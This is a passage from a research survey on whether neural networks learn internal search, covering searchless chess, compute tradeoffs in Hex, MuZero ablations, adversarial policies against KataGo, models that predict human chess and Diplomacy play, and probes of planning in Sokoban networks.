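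The largest network, with 270 million weights in 16 layers, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but its rating against other programs there was 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. In the tournament, the network finished 412 rating points behind the version of Stockfish used to train it, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% in games between them.

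Making the network larger helped, but by less each time. Ratings rose from 2,025 with 9 million weights to 2,259 with 136 million, and then by only 40 points when the number of weights doubled. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether still larger networks would close the gap.

A chess master who reviewed some of the games found occasional tactical mistakes. The network also had trouble finishing games it had already won. The training data gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, so the network couldn't distinguish a mate in three moves from a mate in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans without completing either. Stockfish therefore chose among the network's top five moves when the network rated all of them more than 99% likely to win and Stockfish agreed. This gave the rated player some help from external search, but only in positions where it was already winning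 easily. The network's input also left out the earlier moves of the game, so it needed a separate check to avoid drawing by repetition.

The label "searchless" also needs qualifying because code outside the network compares candidate moves, although it doesn't play any of them forward. The program runs the network once for each legal move, about thirty times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest estimate. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that picks a move in a single pass. At 9 million weights, the single-pass version solved 65.7% of the puzzles and the version that rates each move solved 83.3%, but they attribute much of that difference to the far larger number of training examples that rating every move provides.

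The network had to generalise, because only 14.7% of the positions in the ordinary test set, and 1.33% of the puzzle positions, appeared in its training data. This is good evidence that training can amortise much of Stockfish's search, but it doesn't show what the network computes when it rates a move. Suppose a king is trapped behind its own pawns and an enemy rook can reach the back row. A network could find the checkmate by tracing the rook's move and checking each of the king's replies. Or it could have a feature that responds to a trapped king and an open line, and rate the rook's move highly without considering any reply. Either way, it would solve the puzzle and gain the same rating.

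The effect of adding layers is weak evidence of internal search. With the number of weights held roughly constant, a small network solved 54.7% of puzzles with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with sixteen. Thirty-two layers brought no further gain. Internal search would need several steps in a row, but so would any other calculation done in stages.

### The exchange rate between training and search

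*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search. It uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex suits the purpose because its rules are short and the board can be any size.

Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved copies at many stages of training. The networks ranged from one layer of one unit to eight layers of 1,024 units. Each pair of copies played 1,024 games, and Jones fixed the top of the rating scale with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. He then took copies trained on the largest board and varied the size of their search tree from 1 position to 512. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses the data, notes that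 the tree always had 64 positions during training, so the differences between one copy's results come entirely from search at run time.

For each copy, strength followed an S-shaped curve as the tree grew, rising steeply and then flattening. When Jones compared copies with different amounts of training, he found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much run-time compute at the same strength. This continued until the tree had shrunk to one position, which is no search at all. Because log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, the relation is roughly

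run-time compute ∝ (training compute)^(−1.18)

Suppose a program needs to search a tree of 480 positions to reach a certain rating. With ten times as much training and a network of the same size, it would need about 32 positions, and with a hundred times as much training, about two.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the program will play. Let T be the compute used for training and R the compute used for all the program's later moves. Ten times the training changes the total from T + R to 10T + R/15, which is lower only if R is more than about 9.6 times T. Longer training therefore suits a program that will play billions of moves, and search suits one that will play only a few games. Jones explains the rate by saying that search has to improve play only in the current position, while training has to improve it across all the positions that might arise.

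Jones also found that a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. The same would happen in a very simple form of search, where each player draws as many random numbers as its compute allows and the highest number wins. Jones thinks the similarity may be a coincidence.

The measurement of the exchange rate comes from one game, on a board small enough for a network to learn nearly perfect play in three hours on a single graphics card. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between strength and training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but that relation does not give the exchange rate. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes that a time limit on each move complicates the use of larger networks. A larger network may judge positions better, but if each judgement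 takes ten times as long, the program can examine only a tenth as many before it must move.

### Where MuZero gets its benefit from search

MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of its environment and searches with that, instead of being given the rules of the game. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed MuZero's search piece by piece to find out where the benefit of search came from.

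The experiments used eight tasks. Three involve controlling simulated bodies: swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot), running (Cheetah) and standing (Humanoid). Three are video games: Ms. Pacman, Hero and Minipacman, a small imitation of Ms. Pacman with changeable mazes. The last two are Sokoban and Go on a 9 × 9 board, and most researchers would expect both to depend on planning.

MuZero uses search to set the targets that its network learns to imitate, to choose the moves that generate training data, and to choose moves after training. Hamrick and colleagues tested variants that use search for only some of these purposes. They scored each variant on a scale where a network with random weights gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%, and took the median across the tasks.

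| Variant | Deep search sets targets | Search chooses training moves | Search chooses final moves | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Even the One-Step variant uses the model to look one step ahead when it sets its targets, so it doesn't represent learning without planning. Full MuZero scored 53.3 points higher than this variant, and 43.6 points of that lead remained when the trained agent stopped searching, so about four fifths of the measured benefit came from what the network had learned during training.

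Using search to produce training targets helped more in Cheetah, Sokoban and Go, while using it to choose training moves helped more in the other five tasks. In Hero and Minipacman, agents performed best when they used search only to choose training moves.

In a separate comparison on the seven tasks other than Go, searching at evaluation improved scores by 7.4 percentage points. Search after training helped substantially only in Acrobot and 9 × 9 Go. It didn't in Sokoban, even though Sokoban is a standard test of planning and players can make irreversible mistakes in it. This may be because MuZero already solved 97% of the levels.

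Shallow searches could also help during training. Agents that looked only two steps ahead still learned reasonably well in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees improved performance somewhat in Ms. Pacman, Acrobot, Sokoban and Go, but worsened it in Minipacman. Monte Carlo tree search uses a selection formula to balance promising moves against neglected ones. Doing this deep inside the tree made a difference only in Go. In the other tasks, it was enough to do it for the first move and sample the rest from the policy.

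### How a wrong estimate spoils a search

More search at evaluation sometimes lowered performance. Most of the agents had trained with 10 to 50 simulations per move. When Hamrick and colleagues allowed 625, the median result was 4.7 points below the ordinary setting. An inaccurate model could explain this, since small errors accumulate over a long imagined sequence. But when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, extra search still added only about 2 points over the ordinary setting. Ms. Pacman was an exception. The agent's score there more than doubled, partly because the simulator included information that players don't have, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

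The agents' performance fell sharply when they switched to breadth-first search, which examines every move at one depth before going deeper, rather than using the policy to choose which moves to examine. This happened even with the real simulator and even with very little search. In Sokoban, where there are five actions, five steps of breadth-first search are enough to try each action once and pick the one whose result has the highest estimated value. Agents that did this played much worse than agents that just followed their policy.

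Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to errors in the value function. During training, an agent rarely takes actions that its policy considers bad, so the value function is trained on few of the situations they lead to. Suppose one action is worth 0.6 and the agent estimates it correctly because it takes that action often. Each of the other four is worth 0.3, but the agent's estimate is equally likely to be 0.7 or −0.1. These estimates are right on average, yet the chance that at least one of them is 0.7 is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. An agent that compares all five will therefore nearly always choose a bad action, while one that follows its policy will choose the good one. Considering more options makes this mistake more likely, because any one of them could be overestimated enough to be chosen.

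Comparing every move does not always cause this collapse. In the chess tournament, the AlphaZero and Leela value networks, used for one ply of look-ahead, each beat their own policy network by more than 100 points. So the collapse depends on how accurate the value function is in unusual situations, and a system whose value function is inaccurate outside its usual path may do better with less search.

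This limits what search can do in unfamiliar situations, where it should be most useful. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and then lowered scores. With the real simulator, which predicted exactly where each move led, search helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes in training. But the agents could still misjudge how good the resulting positions were. Their scores levelled off well below what an agent could achieve by training on the new mazes directly, and fell once the search reached 3,125 simulations.

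Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, are more favourable to planning at the moment of action. In tasks that require quick responses, they compared it with background planning, which uses a model to improve stored value estimates before the agent needs them. In older, simpler versions of the two methods, background planning did better. In modern versions, planning at the moment of action did as well or better, including when the task changed. They say this is partly because it can still improve on the learned policy after training, and partly because it updates its value estimates only from real experience, so mistakes in the model don't get stored.

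### Seventeen tasks with room for improvement

A well-trained agent has little to gain from search if it already does nearly everything right. In *Breaking the Performance Ceiling in Reinforcement Learning requires Inference Strategies*, Chalumeau, Rajaonarivonivelomanantsoa and colleagues (2025) instead picked 17 tasks on which no existing method did well, and trained their agents until the agents stopped improving. Thirteen of the tasks involve robots fetching packages in a warehouse without colliding, two involve routing connections on a circuit board without crossing them, and two are battles from the video game StarCraft. On 14 of the 17, the best available agent stayed below 70% of the top normalised score.

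The researchers then gave the agents 30 seconds per problem and enough computing power to make 64 attempts in parallel. Scores rose on every task, by 9.5% to 126.4%. The average gain was 45%, and the median was 36%.

Their idea of search is broader than that in chess programs. An agent attempts the whole problem many times in an exact simulator, and the system keeps the best attempt. They tried four ways of producing the attempts: random sampling from the policy, tree search, further training on the single problem, and COMPASS, which prepares a range of specialised policies in advance and looks for the one that suits the problem. COMPASS did best overall. Tree search failed on the circuit boards but did best on some warehouse tasks when time and computing power were short. Further training sometimes did worse than random sampling because it took time that could have gone on more attempts.

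Keeping the best of many attempts helps a lot unless the policy already succeeds nearly always or almost never does. If a policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, 64 independent attempts will include a success 47% of the time. If it succeeds once in ten, they will almost certainly include one. In Demski's terms, this is selection, where bad attempts do no damage because only the final choice counts. A MuZero agent, by contrast, had to commit to each move as it went, and it searched with a model it had learned.

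These differences explain most of the apparent conflict with Hamrick and colleagues. Search after training helps when the policy is well short of the best result, when a simulator can score the alternatives accurately, and when the system can discard its failures. The number of agents seems less important. All 17 tasks involve several agents, but the agents cooperate and learn together, so none has to predict what another agent's separate search will lead it to do. Chalumeau and colleagues also found that 30 seconds of random sampling raised scores by 37% on Craftax, a single-player survival game.

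### Attacks on the Go program KataGo

Opponents are supposed to make search more valuable because they punish mistakes, and an opponent trained to find one program's weaknesses is an extreme test of this. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training took.

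The attacker plays Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's network usually puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture.

Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 simulations per move, more than it needs to play at a superhuman level, it lost 95.7%. In both tests, KataGo had a small fix for an earlier attack; without the fix, it lost 97.3% at the same amount of search. With a million simulations it lost 82% of 50 games, and with ten million it lost 72% of 50. The difference between the last two results could be chance, given the number of games, but overall KataGo clearly lost less often with more search. With ten million simulations, it takes more than an hour over each move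 on a good home computer, which is longer than most players could wait.

Search corrects a wrong evaluation only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. Suppose the network evaluates the ring as safe until the move before its capture. If the capture is forty moves away, the network makes the same mistake in nearly every position in the tree, so searching more positions mostly reinforces it. As in the mazes, the benefit of search depends on how many moves pass before a mistake becomes apparent.

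A small change in training helped far more against this attacker. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. A network trained this way, using 32 simulations per move, lost none of 50 games to the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when the network used 100,000.

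In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' continued training on such positions. The second alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The third replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, in case the type of network was at fault. New attackers beat all three defences, although some became ineffective when the defender searched more.

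| Defender | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds of training | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
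| Transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. This attack also became less effective as KataGo searched further, whereas the larger-ring attack still won more than half its games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations.

Tseng and colleagues note that people find the different rings about equally easy to defend against. Amateurs can learn to recognise that such a group is in danger, and then need little search to save it. KataGo's network apparently has no general feature for rings and has to learn each variation separately. A better heuristic would help more here than any amount of search KataGo could feasibly run.

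The attacker also used search, which required it to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of predicting them. One assumed that KataGo would play its network's immediate choice. The other ran KataGo's whole search at every step, which is accurate but multiplies the computation by the size of that search. In an earlier attack, which tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon, the attacker won 88% of games against KataGo with eight simulations per move when it simulated the search and 15% when it didn't. For the ring attack, simulating the search brought no improvement when KataGo used up to 128 simulations. The attacker won most of its games even when KataGo used ten million, while predicting that KataGo would not search.

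## Experiments on predicting players who themselves search

The ring attack worked without simulating KataGo's search, which weakens a common argument about tasks with several agents. Kees's draft, *Searching for Search (old)*, suggests that a system may need internal search to predict other systems that search. NicholasKees and janus applied the idea to chess and thought a transformer might have to consider future lines of play to predict people's games.

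Hubinger and colleagues make a different argument, about what training would produce. People often act as optimizers, so a system that reasons about people probably has to reason about optimization, and it could reuse that machinery to do its own optimizing. Predicting someone might even require a process like human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". The argument also applies to tasks that aren't about people, since a network trained on data that people produced may benefit from modelling them.

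Kees's argument fails if learned rules can predict a searching agent well enough. The reuse argument could still hold in that case if training builds the machinery anyway, but it fails if the machinery is too specialised to do anything except predict.

### Predicting a move and choosing a reply

Predicting what another player will do is a different problem from deciding how to respond. Suppose a player can make a safe move worth 0.2 or set a trap. If the opponent falls for the trap, the player wins and scores 1. If not, the player loses and scores −1. When the opponent falls for it with probability p, the trap is worth

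p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so it beats the safe move when p is above 0.6. The player can estimate p without any search, by counting how often similar opponents have fallen for similar traps. The comparison comes afterwards, when the player chooses between the two moves.

A minimax search assumes the best reply, so it sets p, the probability that the opponent falls for the trap, to zero and never sets the trap. That is correct against an expert, but against opponents who fall for the trap 70% of the time, it averages 0.2 when setting the trap would average 0.4. Search can therefore help in a game because there are many possible moves to compare, even if simple rules are enough to predict the opponent. So an experiment in which search improves play doesn't show that search improves prediction.

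### Reasoning about how far others reason

Prediction becomes harder when the other players are also predicting. In a well-known guessing game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Players who choose at random average 50, so someone who expects this should guess 33.3. Someone who expects everyone else to guess 33.3 should guess 22.2, and so on. In a large group, where one guess hardly moves the average, the numbers are:

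| Steps of reasoning | Average guess | Best guess if everyone else stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.9 |

After k steps of reasoning, the guess is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. If everyone guesses zero, nobody can do better by changing their guess, but zero is a poor guess against people who stop earlier. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in 1995, first guesses averaged about 37, so the winning number was about 24.5. The guess after two steps was closest, missing by 2.3. The guess after one step missed by 8.8, the guess after three steps by 9.7, and zero by 24.5.

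The best depth of reasoning is thus one step more than the others use, and going further makes the guess worse. This reasoning involves no search, because each step multiplies the previous answer by two thirds and the player never has to compare guesses. In chess, the corresponding step would be to work out the opponent's best reply, for which there is no such formula.

### Predicting chess moves by imitation

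Chess allows a direct test of whether search helps to predict people, because websites have recorded the moves and ratings of millions of players. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) first tested the idea that a weaker player resembles a program that looks less far ahead. They limited Stockfish to depths from 1 to 15 and counted how often it chose the move that a person had played. Its best results ranged from 35.4% at depth 5 to 41.1% at depth 15. The deepest version predicted players of almost every rating better than the shallower ones did, even players it would easily have beaten, so reducing the depth weakened Stockfish without making it play more like a person.

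They then built Maia, a set of nine networks with AlphaZero's general design. Each network trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900, to predict the move a player would make instead of the best move. They tested the networks on 10,000 other games per band, excluding the first ten plies, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

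Without tree search, each Maia network predicted between 51% and 53% of moves at the skill level where it did best, which was at or close to the level it had trained on. The strongest version of Leela predicted 46%. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added ten rounds of Monte Carlo tree search to Maia, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further rounds made no difference.

This doesn't count heavily against Kees's argument, because the search wasn't a fair model of how people search. A search that replaces a natural human move with any move it rates slightly higher will soon stop playing like the person.

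### A penalty for leaving human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, reversed the result for Maia by changing the settings of the search. Their approach rewards good moves but charges a penalty for departing from what people usually do. For a policy π and a policy τ learned from human games, it aims for a high value of

u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ)

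where u(π) is the expected result and λ sets the size of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all moves of π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)). It is zero when the two policies are the same, and large when π often chooses moves that people hardly ever play.

For a single decision in which each move has a known value Q(a), the best compromise gives each move a probability proportional to τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ). Suppose people play A 80% of the time and B 20%, but a search finds that B is better. The compromise plays B this often:

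| λ | B better by 0.1 | B better by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 97% |
| 0.02 | 97% | over 99.9% |

With λ at 0.1, the search only slightly shifts the odds if the difference is small, but it outweighs the habit if A is a serious blunder. A move that people play one time in a thousand stays rare unless it is far better.

Monte Carlo tree search applies a similar penalty implicitly. In AlphaZero's version, the bonus for neglected moves is larger for moves that the policy considers likely. The constant c that multiplies this bonus therefore controls how closely the search follows the policy. Jacob and colleagues ran 50 simulations per move with different values of c, using the Maia networks for chess and a network trained on professional games for Go. The percentages of human moves predicted were:

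| Players predicted | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

At c = 0.5, where the search follows human habits least, search predicted worse than no search in every row, as in the original Maia experiment. At the best setting, search improved prediction by 0.2 points for the weakest chess players and 1.1 for the strongest. The best setting also let the search depart further from human habits for stronger players. Jacob and colleagues think this fits the idea that stronger players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences in value.

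Adding search made the networks much stronger players but only slightly better at predicting people. The searching versions could win more than 85% of games against the same networks without search.

Another approach estimates how much each person searches. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treated the running time of a search as a hidden quantity and inferred it from the person's choices. In three tasks, including predicting chess moves, this matched or outperformed the usual method of adding random errors to ideal decisions. The inferred running times correlated with measures of skill and task difficulty.

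### Searching longer where people think longer

A fixed amount of search is still unlike human play, since people spend longer on some moves than on others. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a transformer called Allie on 91 million Lichess games to predict the next move, how long a person would take to make it, and the result of the game. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at about 0.70. Allie can run a tree search in which the number of simulations is proportional to the predicted time, with an average of 50 per move.

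On 884,049 positions, Allie predicted 55.7% of moves without search and 55.9% with it. Search helped only with players rated about 2300 or above. A search of 50 simulations on every move also scored 55.9%, so varying the length of the search made almost no difference to accuracy.

Allie then played 7,483 games, shared among four versions of it and Maia, against 2,412 people online. The versions that adjusted to their opponents' ratings performed as follows:

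| Version | Average gap from opponents' strength | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 Elo | 2136 |
| 50 simulations on every move | 80 Elo | 2318 |
| More simulations where people think longer | 49 Elo | 2528 |

Search made a large difference here, and so did its timing. One bad move in a forty-move game lowers accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points but can lose the game, so a model can predict nearly all of an expert's moves and still play much worse than the expert. Random errors from sampling moves don't seem to fully explain the gap, because a version that always played its most likely move, with its rating input set to 2500, reached a rating of only 2260 against the same players.

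Allie also indirectly tests the reuse argument. From the results of human games alone, it learned to estimate who was winning about as reliably as Stockfish did after examining a million positions. Its policy and value function were trained only to predict people, yet they were good enough to guide a search to grandmaster strength. This suggests that some of what a model learns by predicting people can be reused for search, as Hubinger and colleagues supposed. But programmers supplied the loop that generates lines of play and compares them, and the experiment does not show that training would produce one.

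### Better imitation and stronger players

A better network can make up for a lack of search. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) redesigned the transformer around the geometry of the chessboard, with one token for each square and attention that adapts to how the pieces move. Their predictor, Maia-3, has 79 million weights, compared with Allie's 355 million, and correctly predicted 57.1% of moves on Allie's test positions without search. This was 1.4 percentage points better than Allie's policy, a gain seven times as large as the one Allie got from adding search.

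Search should matter most for predicting the strongest players, but averages over all ratings obscure the results for them. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a single-author preprint, adds Stockfish evaluations to a 23-million-weight version of Maia-3 without changing its weights. Stockfish evaluates the sixteen moves that Maia-3 considers most likely, and a small second network uses those evaluations to adjust the moves' probabilities. In blitz games, which allow only a few minutes per player, accuracy in predicting the moves of players rated above 3000 rose from 60.1% to 66.1%.

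Some of that increase could have come from extra training on elite games, so Carlson also trained two copies on the same data, one with Stockfish's results and one without. Stockfish's results reduced the prediction error (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the move played) by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000. The copy trained without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%.

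The evidence is much weaker for players rated below 2800. Matilda's gains for them were under 1%, which Carlson attributes to Maia-3 already predicting these players well. But most of their positions came without Stockfish results, so the small gains are weak evidence about whether search would have helped.

In the top group, accounts that belonged to programs or were flagged for breaking the site's rules made up at least 76% of the data above 3000 before Carlson removed them. Only 105 people remained in the test group, and any who secretly used an engine would make search look more useful than it is. Professional Go games from 2014 and 2015 provide a check because most were played before strong Go programs existed. Search reduced prediction error by 1.8% for those games and by 2.2% for games from 2025, but made almost no difference for strong amateurs.

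These gains don't require simulating how the player thinks. Replacing Stockfish with Leela, which explores moves very differently, gave nearly the same benefit for players rated up to 3000. Neither engine searches like a person, but both find strong moves. Better players choose strong moves more often, so any method of finding such moves predicts their play better, and this would hold even for a grandmaster who played entirely by intuition.

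### Diplomacy

In chess, a player can ignore the opponent's habits and still play well by assuming the best reply. This is much harder in Diplomacy, where seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, all the orders take effect at once, and players need each other's help to make much progress. There may be several sensible ways to cooperate, and each works only if the other players expect it. Drivers face the same problem at a junction, where a rule that a self-driving car has derived on its own is dangerous if everyone else follows a different one.

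Jacob and colleagues therefore added the human-play penalty to a search program for Diplomacy without messages between players. Each turn, the program takes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from a policy trained on human games. A value network estimates the results of combinations of these orders. The program then repeatedly adjusts all the players' policies towards orders that would have done better, while the penalty keeps them close to human play.

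With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation alone, but scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ at 0.001, it predicted people less well than imitation did, but still beat search without a penalty by about 6% in accuracy and 5% in score. Against opponents drawn at random from a pool of eight programs, this version averaged 32.9% of the points, compared with 7.9% for imitation and 31.3% for a similar search without the penalty. An equal share would be 14.3%.

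Search clearly improved play here but, unlike in chess and Go, did not clearly improve prediction. Imitation produced the prediction, and search found a better response to it.

Those opponents were all programs, but later systems from Meta used versions of the method against people. In 2022, two versions of Diplodocus entered a 200-game tournament in which players couldn't exchange messages, and both achieved higher average scores than any of the 62 human participants who played more than two games. Cicero, which also negotiated in writing, played 40 online games the same year and scored more than twice as much as the human players on average. Cicero's result doesn't isolate the value of search, because its success also depended on its messages.

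### When a shortcut is enough

The chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations learned to predict them in a single forward pass. It can't have repeated Stockfish's whole search in 16 layers, so a network can predict a search engine's output without reproducing its search, although this one may have run a smaller search.

How hard it is to predict a program that searches can depend on how long it keeps searching. Suppose a program works on the hash puzzle by trying the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds an answer. An observer has no shortcut for predicting that answer and would have to make just as many trials. But if the program stops after a hundred trials, the observer can predict that it will find nothing and will almost always be right.

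Similarly, simulating KataGo's search helped the attacker in the earlier attack, where searching often changed KataGo's move, but not in the ring attack, where KataGo usually fell into the trap whether or not it searched. A predictor needs to account for another player's search only when that search changes what the player does.

In chess, this happens most often with strong players in positions where the natural move fails because of something several moves later. Maia's accuracy fell for players rated above its training range, and Matilda gained most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake that the person had avoided. The design of that comparison favours search, because it leaves out the people who made the mistake. Unfamiliar positions should cause the same difficulty, since a rule learned from earlier games may miss the detail that refutes the usual move.

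The accuracy tests for Maia, Allie and Matilda all used recorded games, so they did not test predictions against opponents who could adapt to them. Suppose that opponents learn about the trap described earlier and now fall for it only 40% of the time. The trap is then worth −0.2, and a player who relies on old games will keep losing with it. If opponents change slowly, the player can update the estimate from recent games without needing to search.

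If other players change their choices because they expect to be predicted, the player has to reason one step further. In the guessing game, if the first average is 36.7, everyone might then guess two thirds of it, 24.5. A player who foresees this should guess 16.3, which takes one more multiplication. A chess player who expects an opponent to have prepared for a favourite opening has to work out what the opponent has likely prepared and which other openings would avoid it.

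## What has been found inside networks trained on puzzles, mazes and graphs

To learn how a network arrives at its answers, researchers examine its activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. Its skill at playing a game, or at predicting what players will do, doesn't reveal this. Small networks trained on puzzles, mazes and graphs are good subjects because researchers can easily say in advance what a plan would look like.

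### Probes and interventions

A linear probe, the simplest kind of classifier for reading activations, has a list of weights for each possible answer. For each answer, it multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, then picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose two activations are 0.5 and 2, and the weights are (1, 0) for "left" and (−1, 1) for "right". The totals are 0.5 and 1.5, so the probe picks "right".

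An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe extracts. The probe may have computed the answer itself, as a large enough probe could do from a picture of a maze. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe small and training another on the network's raw input for comparison. The activations may also contain information that doesn't affect the network's choice. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations so that the probe's output becomes "left" and check whether the network then goes left.

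Kenneth Li and colleagues used both methods in 2023 on Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far, without ever seeing a board. Probes recovered the positions of the pieces, and when the researchers edited this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board themselves, but credits Neel Nanda and colleagues with resolving this doubt later in 2023. Representing a board is not the same as planning, and to look for plans, researchers turned to a puzzle in which players who act without one do badly.

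### Moves that can't be undone

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets by walking into them and cannot pull them. A box in a corner cannot be moved again. A box against an outer wall can slide along the wall but never leave it, so if its target is one square away from the wall, the single push that put it there makes the level unsolvable. The player may place the other three boxes without difficulty and discover the problem only at the end.

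Dead ends also matter for programs with external search. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) describes a search heuristic trained on dead-end positions as well as successful solutions. The paper links its results on The Witness, a path-drawing puzzle, to the importance of avoiding dead ends.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on up to 900,000 computer-generated Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on an eight-by-eight board. The networks learned from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. They were tested on new levels, where memorised moves would be useless.

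Their most successful design, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), keeps a set of activations for every square of the board and updates each square mainly from its neighbours. The standard version runs its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The network therefore has nine layers of serial computation per move and carries its activations over to the next.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. A large network without recurrence solved 96%. A recurrent network without the grid of squares solved 74%, so recurrence alone was not enough to match the DRC.

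Guez and colleagues then made trained DRC networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. On medium-difficulty levels, the success rate rose by about 5%, while the recurrent network without a grid did not improve. They counted the improvement as a sign of planning, along with learning from little data and performing well on new levels. But all three are features of behaviour, and a network could use extra time to refine almost any calculation.

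### Variety and recurrence in training

The same experiments bear on the argument that training on varied instances favours a general method. With 10,000 training levels, the standard DRC's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. So the network with more room for computation relied less on the particular levels it had seen.

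Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse, even on those levels, than networks trained on a larger collection. Guez and colleagues think a larger collection provides a natural curriculum, in which success on easier levels leads to progress on harder ones, much like a set of mazes with dead ends of different lengths.

The other argument is that shared weights make search easier to learn. Guez and colleagues compared the standard DRC with a version that had nine different layers and a single tick, so it did as much serial computation per move without reusing any layer. The nine-layer version learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for the standard DRC. Reusing weights sped up learning here but wasn't necessary for good results. Both versions carried activations from move to move, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of removing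 memory.

The nine-layer network solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes of testing. An external tree search guided by the smallest DRC solved 94%, but took ten hours.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a standard DRC. They guessed that a Sokoban plan could consist of two facts about each square. One is whether the player will later step onto the square and, if so, from which direction. The other is whether the player will later push a box off it and, if so, in which direction. Each fact has five possible values: the four directions and "never". The correct values depend on what the network does later, so the researchers filled them in after each game ended.

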